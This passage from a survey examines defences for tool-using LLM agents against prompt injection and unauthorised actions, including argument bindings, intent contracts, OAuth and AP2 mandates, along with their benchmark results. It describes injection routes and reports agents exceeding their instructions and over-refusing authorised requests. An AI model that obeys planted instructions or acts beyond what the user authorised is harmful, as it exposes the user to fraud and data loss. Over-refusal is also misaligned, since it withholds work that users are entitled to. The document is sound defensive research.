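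Li, Cao and Xiao measured the effect of removing these parts, using Llama 3.3 70B on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes attacks through tool results and stored memories. With the full system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 44.3% of tasks while under attack. Removing the reviewer hardly changed attack success but reduced completion to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. Removing the argument bindings raised attack success to 24.0%, so the bindings provide most of the protection.

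Another design has a language model judge every call. In the same test, it let through 7.0% of attacks and took 3.6 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.8 times as long.

### ToolFence's results

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL and AttriGuard also stopped every attack, but they completed 43.1% and 61.2% of tasks when there was no attack. In a timing test on 200 AgentDojo runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

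Other benchmarks were harder. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | How the attack reaches the agent | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memories | 40.2% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
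| AgentLAB | Records spread over a long task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

ToolFence's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence for Dana's case than it looks. Li, Cao and Xiao sorted the benchmark's 629 cases and found that 524 require a tool that the user's task doesn't need, so a list of permitted tools could catch them. Only 85 resemble Dana's case, where the tool is right but an argument is wrong. In the separate results for those 85, ToolFence still kept attack success near zero, while a defence that only restricts the choice of tools did noticeably worse.

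The approach is weakest against the attacks in AgentLAB, which spread false information over several records. By the time the agent reaches a harmful step, it looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer may approve a permission that is too broad. With Llama 3.3 70B, 38.3% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence.

### Comparing the plan with the run

AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, represents the policy as one graph and the run as another. The planner produces the authorisation graph, which lists the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each sensitive argument. Another language model builds the second graph, which records what the agent did. This model reads everything the agent read, so an attacker can cause it to misreport why the agent chose a value. AuthGraph takes only the sequence of calls and their arguments from the second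 graph and checks the sources against the original tool results.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a false flight code, and the agent tries to book it. The authorisation graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The code doesn't appear in those results, so AuthGraph detects the substitution without having to recognise the listing as malicious.

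For Dana, the authorisation graph would require the payee to come from the file reader. Account 4471 passes because it is in the bill. The published method is weak when an exact match fails, as it does for 9026, because AuthGraph then leaves the decision to a language model. That model sees only text from the approved source, here the bill, and its instructions let it object only if it can quote an injected sentence that demands the value. The bill contains no such sentence, so a model that followed its instructions exactly would let the payment to 9026 through.

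AuthGraph also identifies sources by tool, not by individual document, so it would have trouble if the stranger's account number had come from another file.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. When not under attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks, compared with 79% with no defence. When Wang, Li and Tian removed the check on arguments, 18% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, where plans change, AuthGraph performed much better than CaMeL, completing 51% of tasks, compared with 53% with no defence, while 2% of attacks succeeded. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AuthGraph reduced task completion more, from 50% to 37%.

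### Learning which action is better

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces explicit rules with a trained model. The model uses four kinds of evidence: trusted material such as the user's request, external material such as tool results, the action the agent proposes, and an alternative, which may be a refusal or a different way to continue the task.

Yan and colleagues want the model to learn that the user or the system's operator must authorise the operation and its target, while external material may supply other details. In their example, the user names account B as the recipient of a payment, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount but not the recipient. Dana's case is harder because she authorised a recipient by referring to a document. PROVISO has no rule for this case and would have to learn how to handle it from examples.

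The model estimates a value *V* for each option, meaning how likely it is to be both safe and useful. If *P*₀ is the proposed action, *P*₁ the alternative and *τ* a margin that developers set on data kept apart from the final test, it chooses the alternative when

*V*(*P*₁) − *V*(*P*₀) > *τ*

This comparison includes what is lost if the system refuses a call. If the alternative is a payment to the correct account, the system can prevent the attack and still pay the bill.

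On AgentDojo, PROVISO judges whole runs rather than individual calls. Two existing defences each complete the task in a copy of the simulated environment, and PROVISO picks one of the two runs to carry out. Attacks succeeded in 0.28% of cases, and the agent completed 85.4% of tasks while under attack. Used alone, the two defences had attack success rates of 0.20% and 0.32%, and each completed about 81% of tasks. PROVISO therefore improved the completion rate by around four points without making the agent much safer. To use this method, a real bank would have to provide a copy of its systems for the agent's trial runs.

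It is also unclear how much PROVISO relies on provenance. In a separate test of detecting malicious add-on packages for agents, Yan and colleagues removed the tags that mark each text's role. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 85.8 to 85.3, which could be chance. They trained the model separately for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed against it. An explicit binding has the practical advantage that a developer can read it and see why the mediator refused a payment.

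### Outside instructions that the task needs

Some tasks can't succeed unless the agent follows instructions from outsiders. Suppose a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails the user a one-time code, and its login page contains an instruction to find the code and enter it. Li, Cao and Xiao use this case to argue against discarding every outside instruction. AgentDyn places at least one helpful instruction in each task, at a point the agent has to pass. On those tasks, some filters that look for injected instructions reduced the completion rate to almost zero.

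The mediator can apply a policy derived from the user's request without judging whether the page is trustworthy in general. The user asked to log in to this site, and entering a code there is part of logging in. The mediator can therefore allow the agent to search the mailbox for the code and require it to send the code only to that site. The page's instruction helps the agent find the next step, but the permission comes from the user's request. That request would not cover forwarding the code to someone else, even if the page told the agent to do so.

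The mediator also has to check what the code is for. In one of AuthGraph's test cases, a user asks an agent to transfer a software project to a colleague. An attacker gets the agent to ask to delete a project as well, and the agent then tries to confirm with the code from the deletion request. The code comes from the mailbox, as the policy requires, but it belongs to the wrong operation. AuthGraph refuses it because it cannot connect the code to the transfer's confirmation email.

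If Dana asks an agent to read her inbox and answer anything urgent, no planner can list the replies in advance. AuthGraph marks steps like this for replanning. When the agent reaches one, the planner runs again with the new material and adds further steps, using only tools from a list fixed at the start. Because the planner is now reading outside text, the original guarantee doesn't cover the new steps. An attacker who influences them can use only the listed tools, but may still do harm with those. Zhou and Zhang suggest something similar for an employee whose agent works through a manager's task list. The grant can allow instructions from that list, within a bounded set of actions.

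### When the policy is wrong

Everything a mediator does depends on the policy, and a language model usually writes it. *Agenra* leaves the job of checking the model's interpretation of the request to the application, and states the consequence plainly: if the policy omits a requirement, the mediator cannot enforce it. For Dana, the result depends on how the compiler classifies a single argument:

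| Binding for the payee | Payment to 4471 | Payment to 9026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attested in the request | Refuse | Refuse |
| Derived from the bill | Allow | Refuse |
| Derived from the bill or the mailbox | Allow | Allow |
| Free | Allow | Allow |

Only one of these policies matches what she asked for. She would notice an overly strict policy because the bill would remain unpaid, but an overly loose one would work normally until somebody exploited it. AuthGraph's planner must write a source rule for every sensitive argument, because the checker silently skips any argument without one. The stricter version of *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* blocks tools it doesn't recognise, which is safer.

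Li, Cao and Xiao also tested how narrow a capability has to be. They collected proposed calls from AgentDojo's banking tasks and from ASB, and added some that used a permission at the wrong stage or more often than it allowed. On the banking tasks, a capability that named only the tool let through 89.3% of the unauthorised calls. This fell to 84.5% when the capability also specified the required source of each argument, to 45.2% when the stage was added, and to 6.0% when a limit on uses was added. The last two conditions had such large effects partly because the researchers had added many violations of those kinds. No version blocked a legitimate call. The five unauthorised calls that passed all the conditions came from a task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number.

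## Is a value from a trusted source one that the user authorised?

Most of the checks described so far could stop the payment to account 9026 because the number came from a stranger. Suppose instead that 9026 is an account the company no longer uses but is still in Dana's list of saved payees. The agent looks up the company there and pays 9026. Nobody has attacked Dana, and most developers would trust her list, but she asked the agent to pay the account on the bill.

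### The wrong address from the right directory

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, opens with a similar case. A user asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". In one version, a web page contains an instruction to use an outside address, and a provenance check blocks the email because the page is untrusted. In the other version, there is no such instruction, but the agent takes legal-team@company.com from the company directory instead of the manager's address, manager@company.com. The provenance check accepts the wrong address because the directory is a trusted source.

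Ameur and colleagues call a value "trusted-but-unauthorised" when it comes from a trusted source but the user did not authorise it. Such a value can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider.

More detailed provenance rules can have the same gap. AuthGraph, the system by Wang, Li and Tian, requires each sensitive argument to come from an approved tool. If its planner approves the company directory as a source of recipients, every address in the directory passes. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets a minimum level of trust and a list of forbidden origins for each argument, and the legal team's address would presumably pass both checks. Ameur and colleagues ran neither system, so it is unclear how often AuthGraph's planner would write a rule that broad.

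Agents make this kind of mistake without any attacker. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks in which a name or description could fit several people, documents or events. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking, they applied it to the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. They did worst on calendar tasks where the right event depended on its date, almost always rescheduling the wrong one. Some errors were unavoidable because a few requests had no single correct answer and the models were not allowed to ask.

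Babu and Indukuri also tested a gate that lets a call through only if the best match is good enough and clearly better than the second best. It eliminated the wrong targets, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% without the gate to 32% with it. In 60% of all runs, the gate held back a request that had a correct answer.

Agents may also take a whole action that the user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent suggests some, but also archives and deletes some of the emails. None was important, so the agent would pass a test that checks only for harm.

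Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and ran them on four models in three agent programs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.6% when someone had planted malicious text and 23.5% when the pressure to overstep came from ordinary material, such as the agent's memory or a colleague's message. A defence against planted text would therefore miss many unauthorised actions. Because the tasks derive from known failures, these percentages don't predict how often agents overstep in daily use.

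### Checking the value as well as the source

IntentFlow, the mediator that Ameur and colleagues built, also checks the value itself. It uses an intent contract, which lists the action the user authorised and the expected values of its main arguments. A language model drafts the contract from the user's request, and ordinary code tidies it up. A hand-compiled directory of aliases turns "my manager" into manager@company.com.

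IntentFlow applies its strictest rules to authority-bearing arguments. In an email these are the recipient and any attachment, in a calendar event the participants, in a file operation the path, and in a database query the endpoint, meaning the address of the service that receives it. For an argument *a* with value *v*, the rule is

allow *v* only if authorised by intent(*v*, *a*) ∧ allowed by provenance(*v*, *a*)

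Suppose the agent proposes this email:

```
request:   "Send the Q3 summary to my manager."
contract:  action = send_email
           recipient = manager@company.com
call:      send_email(recipient = "legal-team@company.com",
                      subject = "Q3 summary", body = ...)
```

IntentFlow first looks up the role of `recipient`, which is authority-bearing. It converts the address to a standard form, so that look-alike or invisible characters can't disguise it, and searches for it in the material the agent has read. It finds the address in the directory and labels it as coming from an internal document. The address appears in neither the contract nor the wording of the request, so IntentFlow blocks the call without examining the remaining arguments.

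If the agent had used the manager's address, the recipient would pass and IntentFlow would then check the subject and body, which may come from documents because they are content. IntentFlow gives each argument one of four verdicts: allow, rewrite the value, ask the user, or block. The strictest verdict applies to the whole call.

The three candidate recipients come out like this:

| | Manager's address | Legal team's address, from the directory | Outside address, from the web page |
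|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by provenance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorised by intent | Yes | No | No |
| Decision | Allow | Block | Block |

Dana's bill fits this scheme less well. Like Hossen's envelope, a contract written from her request would contain no account number. If IntentFlow had a payment tool, its strict version would therefore refuse both 4471 and 9026. Another version, which refers doubtful values to the user, would ask Dana about 4471.

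"My manager" refers to a person whose address is already settled, so the agent should not accept a different one from a directory, whereas "the payee named in the bill" authorises whatever account the bill contains. Li, Cao and Xiao, who developed ToolFence, allow for the second case in a prompt for a language model that judges individual calls. A value copied from a tool's output counts as supported if the user explicitly asked the agent to get that kind of value from that source. A contract for Dana would need the equivalent of ToolFence's derived binding to tie the account to the bill. The agent could not then take the account from her list of saved payees, however trustworthy that list is.

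### What the tests of IntentFlow show

Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material, along with 50 legitimate tasks. The attacks covered recipients, endpoints, file paths and meeting participants, and in a few the right value was used for a different purpose. A check on provenance alone let all 50 attacks run. IntentFlow let none run and completed all 50 legitimate tasks.

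That gap follows largely from the design. Every document in the set was trusted, so nothing could fail a provenance check, while IntentFlow received contracts into which the researchers had written the intended values.

A check in the style of CaMeL also blocked all 50 attacks, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because it required every value to appear word for word in the request. Three of those tasks used an alias for a person and 13 used one for an endpoint. IntentFlow could resolve those aliases. Most of the difficulty in being strict about values lies in working out what an alias such as "my manager" refers to, since values that users write out are easy to check.

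A larger benchmark has 200 attacks, each paired with a legitimate version of the same task:

| Defence | Attacks executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Provenance only | 50.5% | 100% |
| Intent only, for recipients, participants, paths and endpoints | 37.0% | 100% |
| CaMeL-style check | 37.0% | 100% |
| IntentFlow without its extra checks on queries and endpoints | 24.0% | 100% |
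| IntentFlow | 12.0% | 100% |

IntentFlow executed none of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments and none of the 34 on database queries. All 24 successful attacks altered content (email subjects, event descriptions or the text of files). An attacker could therefore still get a misleading message delivered to the recipient the user intended. The 12% attack success rate depends on how many attacks on content the benchmark contains.

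The provenance check contributed little here. It accounted for at most 16 of the blocked attacks, those on attachments and event dates, because the intent check had already caught the wrong recipients, participants, paths and endpoints. However, the intent check was given correct contracts. Provenance might have mattered more if a model had misread some of the requests, but Ameur and colleagues did not measure this.

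#### What the researchers supplied by hand

These tests assume other things besides correct contracts. On the larger benchmark, IntentFlow was given labels showing which documents contained injected text, which something would have to detect in real use. The researchers also declared the role of every argument. When they used software to infer the roles for other developers' tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, and IntentFlow would not apply the strict check to those.

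The researchers replaced the prepared contracts with model-written ones on all 400 tasks of the larger benchmark, and no decision changed. They take this as a sign that contracts are easy to write for this benchmark, since later checks may hide a model's errors.

The alias lists are another weak point. In a separate test on endpoints, IntentFlow stopped all 30 attacks but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests, because it could not match the others to its list. Asking the user about the unresolved cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly. IntentFlow can also be too permissive. For most arguments, it accepts any value written in the request, whatever the user said about it. For example, it can accept a file that the user named as the source of a copy as the destination, and it would presumably accept an address that the user mentioned only to rule it out.

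The comparisons with other defences are also approximate. Ameur and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions, without the language models that some of the originals use, and they make no claim about which system is best. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, if the contract is right, comparing values with it stops errors that no check on the source can detect.

### Can a system know what the user intended?

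Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no system can verify intent. A system can predict whether a payment will stay under 100 dollars and confirm afterwards that it did, but it cannot similarly confirm that the user wanted the payment, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. Feedback is a poor substitute, since people judge an action partly by how it turned out and may accept a result they never asked for.

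Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a definite pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action fits the user's intent. Actions that are harder to undo should require a higher estimate. They acknowledge that nobody can calibrate this threshold properly, because that would require knowing what users intended.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) avoids part of this problem by defining intent without reference to the user's mind. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, inferred intent is the software's interpretation, and authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow. Their system writes the result into a short-lived certificate, which can narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. If the software misreads Dana's request, the agent still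 can't do anything that her bank would refuse.

That guarantee is useful but limited, because a badly written certificate can stay within Dana's permissions and still exceed her request. In Zhu and Wang's runs with real models, no unsafe action completed, but the system accepted unsafe authority at rates between 9% and 27% in drafts that never ran. They say the main remaining bottleneck is the precision of the certificates.

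They also suggest how to handle requests that can't be settled at the start. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The system issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user chooses a record. Dana's errand could work the same way, with one certificate for reading the bill and another for paying the account in it, though she would have to take part twice.

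Checking the words of a request is more realistic than checking what the user had in mind, and IntentFlow's contracts are also designed to check the words. Bhatia and Neuman's objection still applies. "My manager" may mean a line manager or a project manager, and a contract that picks one is still a guess, even if the code enforces it without error.

### The user asked, but has no right to it

The converse problem arises when the user starts an action and intends exactly what the agent is about to do, but isn't entitled to it. This happened with Hardy's compiler, where the user who named the billing file wanted the output to go there. It can also happen with an agent that serves several people and has wider access than some of them.

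*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make these decisions themselves. The paper first examines four related open-source agent programs, including OpenClaw. None gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do, and the paper found nothing that checks a tool call against the sender's permissions. OpenClaw's policy is that each installation serves one trusted operator, which makes these omissions reasonable for a personal assistant but not for an agent that a team shares.

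The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios, all set in a fictional consulting firm where, for example, only the Head of Strategy may access personnel files. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact about authority differs, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

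The pairs form three groups of 45. In the first, the user's permissions change. For instance, the Head of Strategy asks for a personnel file, and then a contractor makes the same request. In the second, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo from either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. In the third, the memo's author is always a verified colleague, but the session's permissions may or may not cover the task. This group tests whether a model treats a trusted source as permission.

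Siu and colleagues ran ten models in April and May 2026. They gave the models a label showing who wrote each document, a list of permissions, both, or neither. These are the average shares of pairs passed:

| What decides the right answer | Neither | Source label | Permission list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | 4.9% | 6.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| The memo's author | 6.2% | 49.6% | 35.8% | 46.2% |
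| The session's permissions, with a trusted author | 6.2% | 4.9% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Without the source label or the permission list, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so it can pass only by chance. The source label helped only where the source decided the answer. The permission list also helped somewhat with the memos, but in that group the accompanying text identified the author too.

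Even with both, the models passed only about half of the pairs. The extra information raised correct refusals from 40% to 86%, but the models still completed only about 63% of the authorised requests. In a sample of failures on authorised requests, the models justified 22% of their refusals by saying the material was sensitive, although the user was entitled to it. In another 12%, they said authorisation was missing when it was present. Some of the other failures came from the test itself, for example when a model ran out of turns.

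Siu and colleagues then calculated that a perfect check, blocking every unauthorised call, would raise the average score only from 49% to 63%, because a check can refuse a call but can't make the agent propose one. For permissions, such a check is a simple lookup. For the memos, it would need provenance to identify which document led to the call.

The memo scenarios also assume a policy that lets a verified colleague give the agent work. In a company where only the user may do that, the agent should refuse those tasks too. A source label identifies the author, but someone still has to decide what that author may ask for.

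### Three separate conditions

An action needs permission, an acceptable origin and a match with the user's request. The framework that Siu and colleagues published in March 2026 makes a similar division. It requires that the agent pursue an authorised objective, that each action serve that objective, that instructions come from authenticated sources, and that information flows respect permissions. The first two requirements concern intent, the third origin, and the fourth permission.

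Each condition can fail while the other two hold:

| Case | Permission | Origin | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor asks for a personnel file that only the Head of Strategy may read | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A user who may share client files asks the agent to do the tasks in a memo, and an unverified outsider wrote the memo | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The agent emails the legal team, using the company directory, when the user asked for the manager | Holds | Holds | Fails |

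In the second case, the action counts as intended because the user asked for whatever tasks the memo contained. A row-level check or Sharma and Grossman's AC4A could catch the first case but would allow the other two.

The stranger's message with account 9026 fails both the origin check and the intent check, so either one could stop that payment. A developer who tested only on cases like this could remove one check without seeing any change in the results.

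## How can a user's authority be carried to other agents and services?

A mediator such as ToolFence runs beside the agent and has access to both Dana's request and the trace. Her bank belongs to another company, and so may any outside agent that takes over part of the errand. They receive only what arrives with the call, so the bank can't compare a payment with her request. The call therefore has to carry a record of what Dana authorised, in a form that other companies can verify.

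### What an OAuth consent screen grants

When Dana connects her agent to the bank through OAuth, the bank shows her a consent screen. It names the program requesting access, called the client, and the permissions requested, called scopes, such as "view balances" or "make payments". If she agrees, the bank issues the client an access token. These tokens often expire quickly, but the bank may also issue a longer-lived credential for fetching new ones, so the connection can last until Dana revokes it.

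Dana has approved a program, some permissions and a period of time, but not a particular bill, which may not have existed when she gave her approval. *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (Stuff, August 2026), by Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The user may have approved the connection weeks earlier, and the token still permits a purchase, so the retailer completes the sale. The company that runs the agent never passes on the instruction not to buy.

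### Standards that add detail

The simplest addition is the agent's identity. Jones et al. (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another, and distinguish two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Dana, and the bank can't tell the agent from her. With delegation, the token identifies both, using an actor claim called `act`. A token for Dana's errand might contain:

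```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://bank.example/payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "danas-bill-agent" }
}
```

Here `sub` is the user, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `act` is the agent acting for the user. The `act` claim would let Hossen's gate detect that an agent was driving the session, which it needed to do. The bank could then apply stricter rules to the agent than to Dana. But `act` only identifies the agent, and the scope still covers payments to both 4471 and 9026.

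Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, describe the action more precisely. This standard comes from the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which also publishes the main OAuth specifications. It lets a program ask for permission in structured fields instead of a short scope name. One of its examples is a request to pay 123.50 euros to a particular merchant's account. Adapted to Dana, it would be:

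```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorAccount": { "id": "4471" }
}
```

If Dana approves this request and the bank enforces it, the resulting token can't be used to pay 9026. However, the program making the request fills in the account number. An agent that had already chosen 9026 would ask for permission to pay 9026, and the bank would have no reason to object. Dana could still refuse, but only if she noticed the wrong number.

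With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the program asks the service to contact the user directly, usually on a phone, and receives a token if the user agrees there. An agent that controls only Dana's browser therefore can't press the approval button for her, which Hossen's agents were able to do. A basic CIBA request identifies the user and the scopes, and may include a short message for the user to read. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists the combination of CIBA and Rich Authorization Requests among earlier designs that tie a separate approval to an action's details.

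Transaction tokens are used after the request arrives. Several internal services may handle one payment, and passing Dana's original token to all of them would give each more authority than it needs. Instead, one service issues a short-lived token for this transaction, and the others pass it along unchanged. The token identifies the user and the service that requested it, and can include the transaction's details and purpose. This prevents an internal service from changing the payee unnoticed, but if the payee was already wrong when the request arrived, the token will contain the same error.

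| Standard | User | Agent | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | Yes | The connected program | Scopes | No |
| Token exchange with an actor claim | Yes | Yes | Scopes and target service | No |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes | The connected program | Details such as amount and account | At most a payment reference |
| CIBA | Yes | The connected program | Scopes | Only if the message mentions it |
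| Transaction token | Yes | The requesting service, and not necessarily the agent | Details of the transaction | Yes, as the issuing service understood it |

The existing specifications don't yet have a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across access tokens and transaction tokens (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). An agent that one company can identify may therefore be missing from the next company's records.

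### Who is making the statement?

When a system records a purpose, it matters whose account of that purpose it records. Several 2026 proposals try to answer this question. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the IETF for discussion that expire after six months unless replaced. None of the three below is a standard. As of 5 December 2026, the June version of the delegation receipt draft was due to expire in ten days. The May version of the intent declaration draft had expired in late November, and the March version of the intent chain draft had expired on 19 September.

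Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a receipt that the user reviews and signs with their own key before the agent starts. The receipt lists permitted actions, prohibited actions, a time window and a fingerprint of the instructions that the operator (the company that built or runs the agent) gave it. It goes into a public log that nobody can rewrite. If the operator later changes the instructions, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the user doesn't have to rely on the operator's version of what they agreed to.

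The central part of her receipt might be:

```json
"allowedActions": [
  { "operation": "read",    "resource": "bill.txt" },
  { "operation": "execute", "resource": "payments/account-4471" }
]
```

This excludes 9026. But Nelson forbids natural language in the scope, so Dana can't write "the payee named in the bill", and these entries have no separate field for the 100 dollars. Nelson suggests that the agent first try the task in a sandbox and draft the list from whatever it tries to use. But the sandbox gives no access to real resources, so the agent presumably couldn't learn the account number there. Dana could instead sign a receipt for reading the bill and later a "micro-receipt" for the payment, much as Zhu and Wang would issue two certificates.

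In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the agent declares its goal, reasons and confidence to a policy-enforcing component before each action. That component logs the declaration, decides whether to allow the action, and afterwards checks whether the action matched the declaration. A mismatch triggers human review.

Such a log would help an investigator, because the agent can't invent its reasons after the event, but it wouldn't show that Dana agreed. If the stranger's message has convinced the agent that the company now uses account 9026, the agent will declare that it is paying the bill to 9026 and then do exactly that. Sato contrasts these declarations with a separate proposal for an authorisation that a person signs before the session. A bank could reasonably use the agent's declaration to refuse a payment or ask questions, but shouldn't accept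 it as permission.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent and filter sign a fingerprint of the text it received and another of the text it produced. Each step's output fingerprint must equal the next step's input fingerprint, so a change between steps breaks the chain. The token carries a single fingerprint of the whole chain, and a log holds the entries. Despite its name, the intent chain does not record either party's intentions.

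For example, one agent might read Dana's mailbox and another make payments. If 9026 first appears in the mailbox agent's output, that agent's operator can't later blame the payment agent, provided somebody has kept the text the fingerprints refer to. Krishnan and colleagues intend the chain mainly for such disputes. They recommend only light checks at the time of most requests, partly because the receiving service has the token but not the text. They reserve full verification for risky operations such as transfers. Even a fully verified chain would show only that the agents had handled the wrong account number without tampering.

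### A purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, combines several of these ideas in a working design for purchases. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Version 0.2 added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

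AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on ordinary code to check signed records called mandates. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and the merchant's payment processor both check the payment mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means.

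A mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed mandate covers one finished purchase. Who signs depends on whether the user is there:

| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished purchase | Limits on a later purchase |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Signed with the user's key |
| Closed mandates | Signed with the user's key | Signed with the agent's key |

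The agent drafts the mandate, and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The trusted surface displays the draft and signs it if the user agrees. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets the company that provides the agent sign, after its trusted surface has obtained the user's consent, so a signature made with "the user's key" may not come from the user. Merchants then have to trust the company's claim that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user controls.

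In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants a particular pair of gold trainers from one merchant and leaves the agent to buy them. The open mandates allow one pair, that merchant and at most 200 dollars. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them. The purchase then proceeds as follows:

1. The merchant creates and signs a checkout for one pair at 199 dollars.
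2. The agent creates closed checkout and payment mandates, each containing a fingerprint of that checkout, and signs them with its own key.
3. The credential provider verifies the signatures and checks that the payee is on the user's list and that 199 dollars is within the limit. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
4. The merchant checks that the fingerprint matches its latest checkout and that the items and the merchant are ones the user allowed.
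5. The payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to this checkout, and the merchant and processor return signed receipts.

If the agent tried to buy a second pair in the same checkout, the merchant would refuse because the quantity would be wrong. If the merchant doesn't understand a limit, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then ask for the user to return and approve the finished purchase directly.

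AP2 began with card payments, and bank transfers like Dana's were on its roadmap. If the company that sent her bill accepted AP2, her open payment mandate could contain these limits, with amounts in cents:

```json
{ "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
  "allowed": [ { "id": "account-4471", "name": "The company" } ] },
{ "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "USD", "min": 10000, "max": 10000 }
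```

A payment to 9026 fails the first limit, whatever the agent has read. But as with the delegation receipt, somebody has to know the correct account before Dana signs. An agent that searched the mailbox first could put 9026 in the draft, and the trusted surface would display it as written. AP2 allows new types of limit, so a developer could define one that ties the payee to a particular bill, but every company that checks the mandate would need to support it.

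### What happened when researchers attacked AP2

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published tests of AP2's reference code, version 0.2.0, against twelve attacks on approvals. Seven didn't apply to the code. The constraint checks blocked all three attacks that tried to get a different payment past a signed mandate. The amount is a single whole number, so an agent can't hide a large payment behind a second figure that cancels it out. The code compares payees by identifier, so a misleading display name doesn't redirect the money. An agent also couldn't change a payee or currency that the user had fixed in advance.

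The other two attacks partly succeeded. AP2's sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the check uses the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user. Kodathala and colleagues found this by reading the card's source code, without running it.

The other weakness is in the running budget. AP2's specification requires whoever checks a budget to add up earlier payments, but the code does so only if the integrator (the company building AP2 into its product) stores the running total and supplies it for each check. With a $150 budget and no stored total, two $100 payments would both pass. Kodathala and colleagues consider both weaknesses the integrator's to fix, since neither breaks the signed mandate.

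Repeated payments raise a similar problem even without a budget, because a second payment of 100 dollars to 4471 also satisfies both limits in Dana's mandate. Under AP2, the agent's developer should prevent this, ideally with ordinary code that controls the signing key and won't sign again unless the first attempt was rejected. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. If an attacker controlled the signing code as well as the model, Dana would depend on a check that her provider might not have built.

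### When the records are good and the purchase is still wrong

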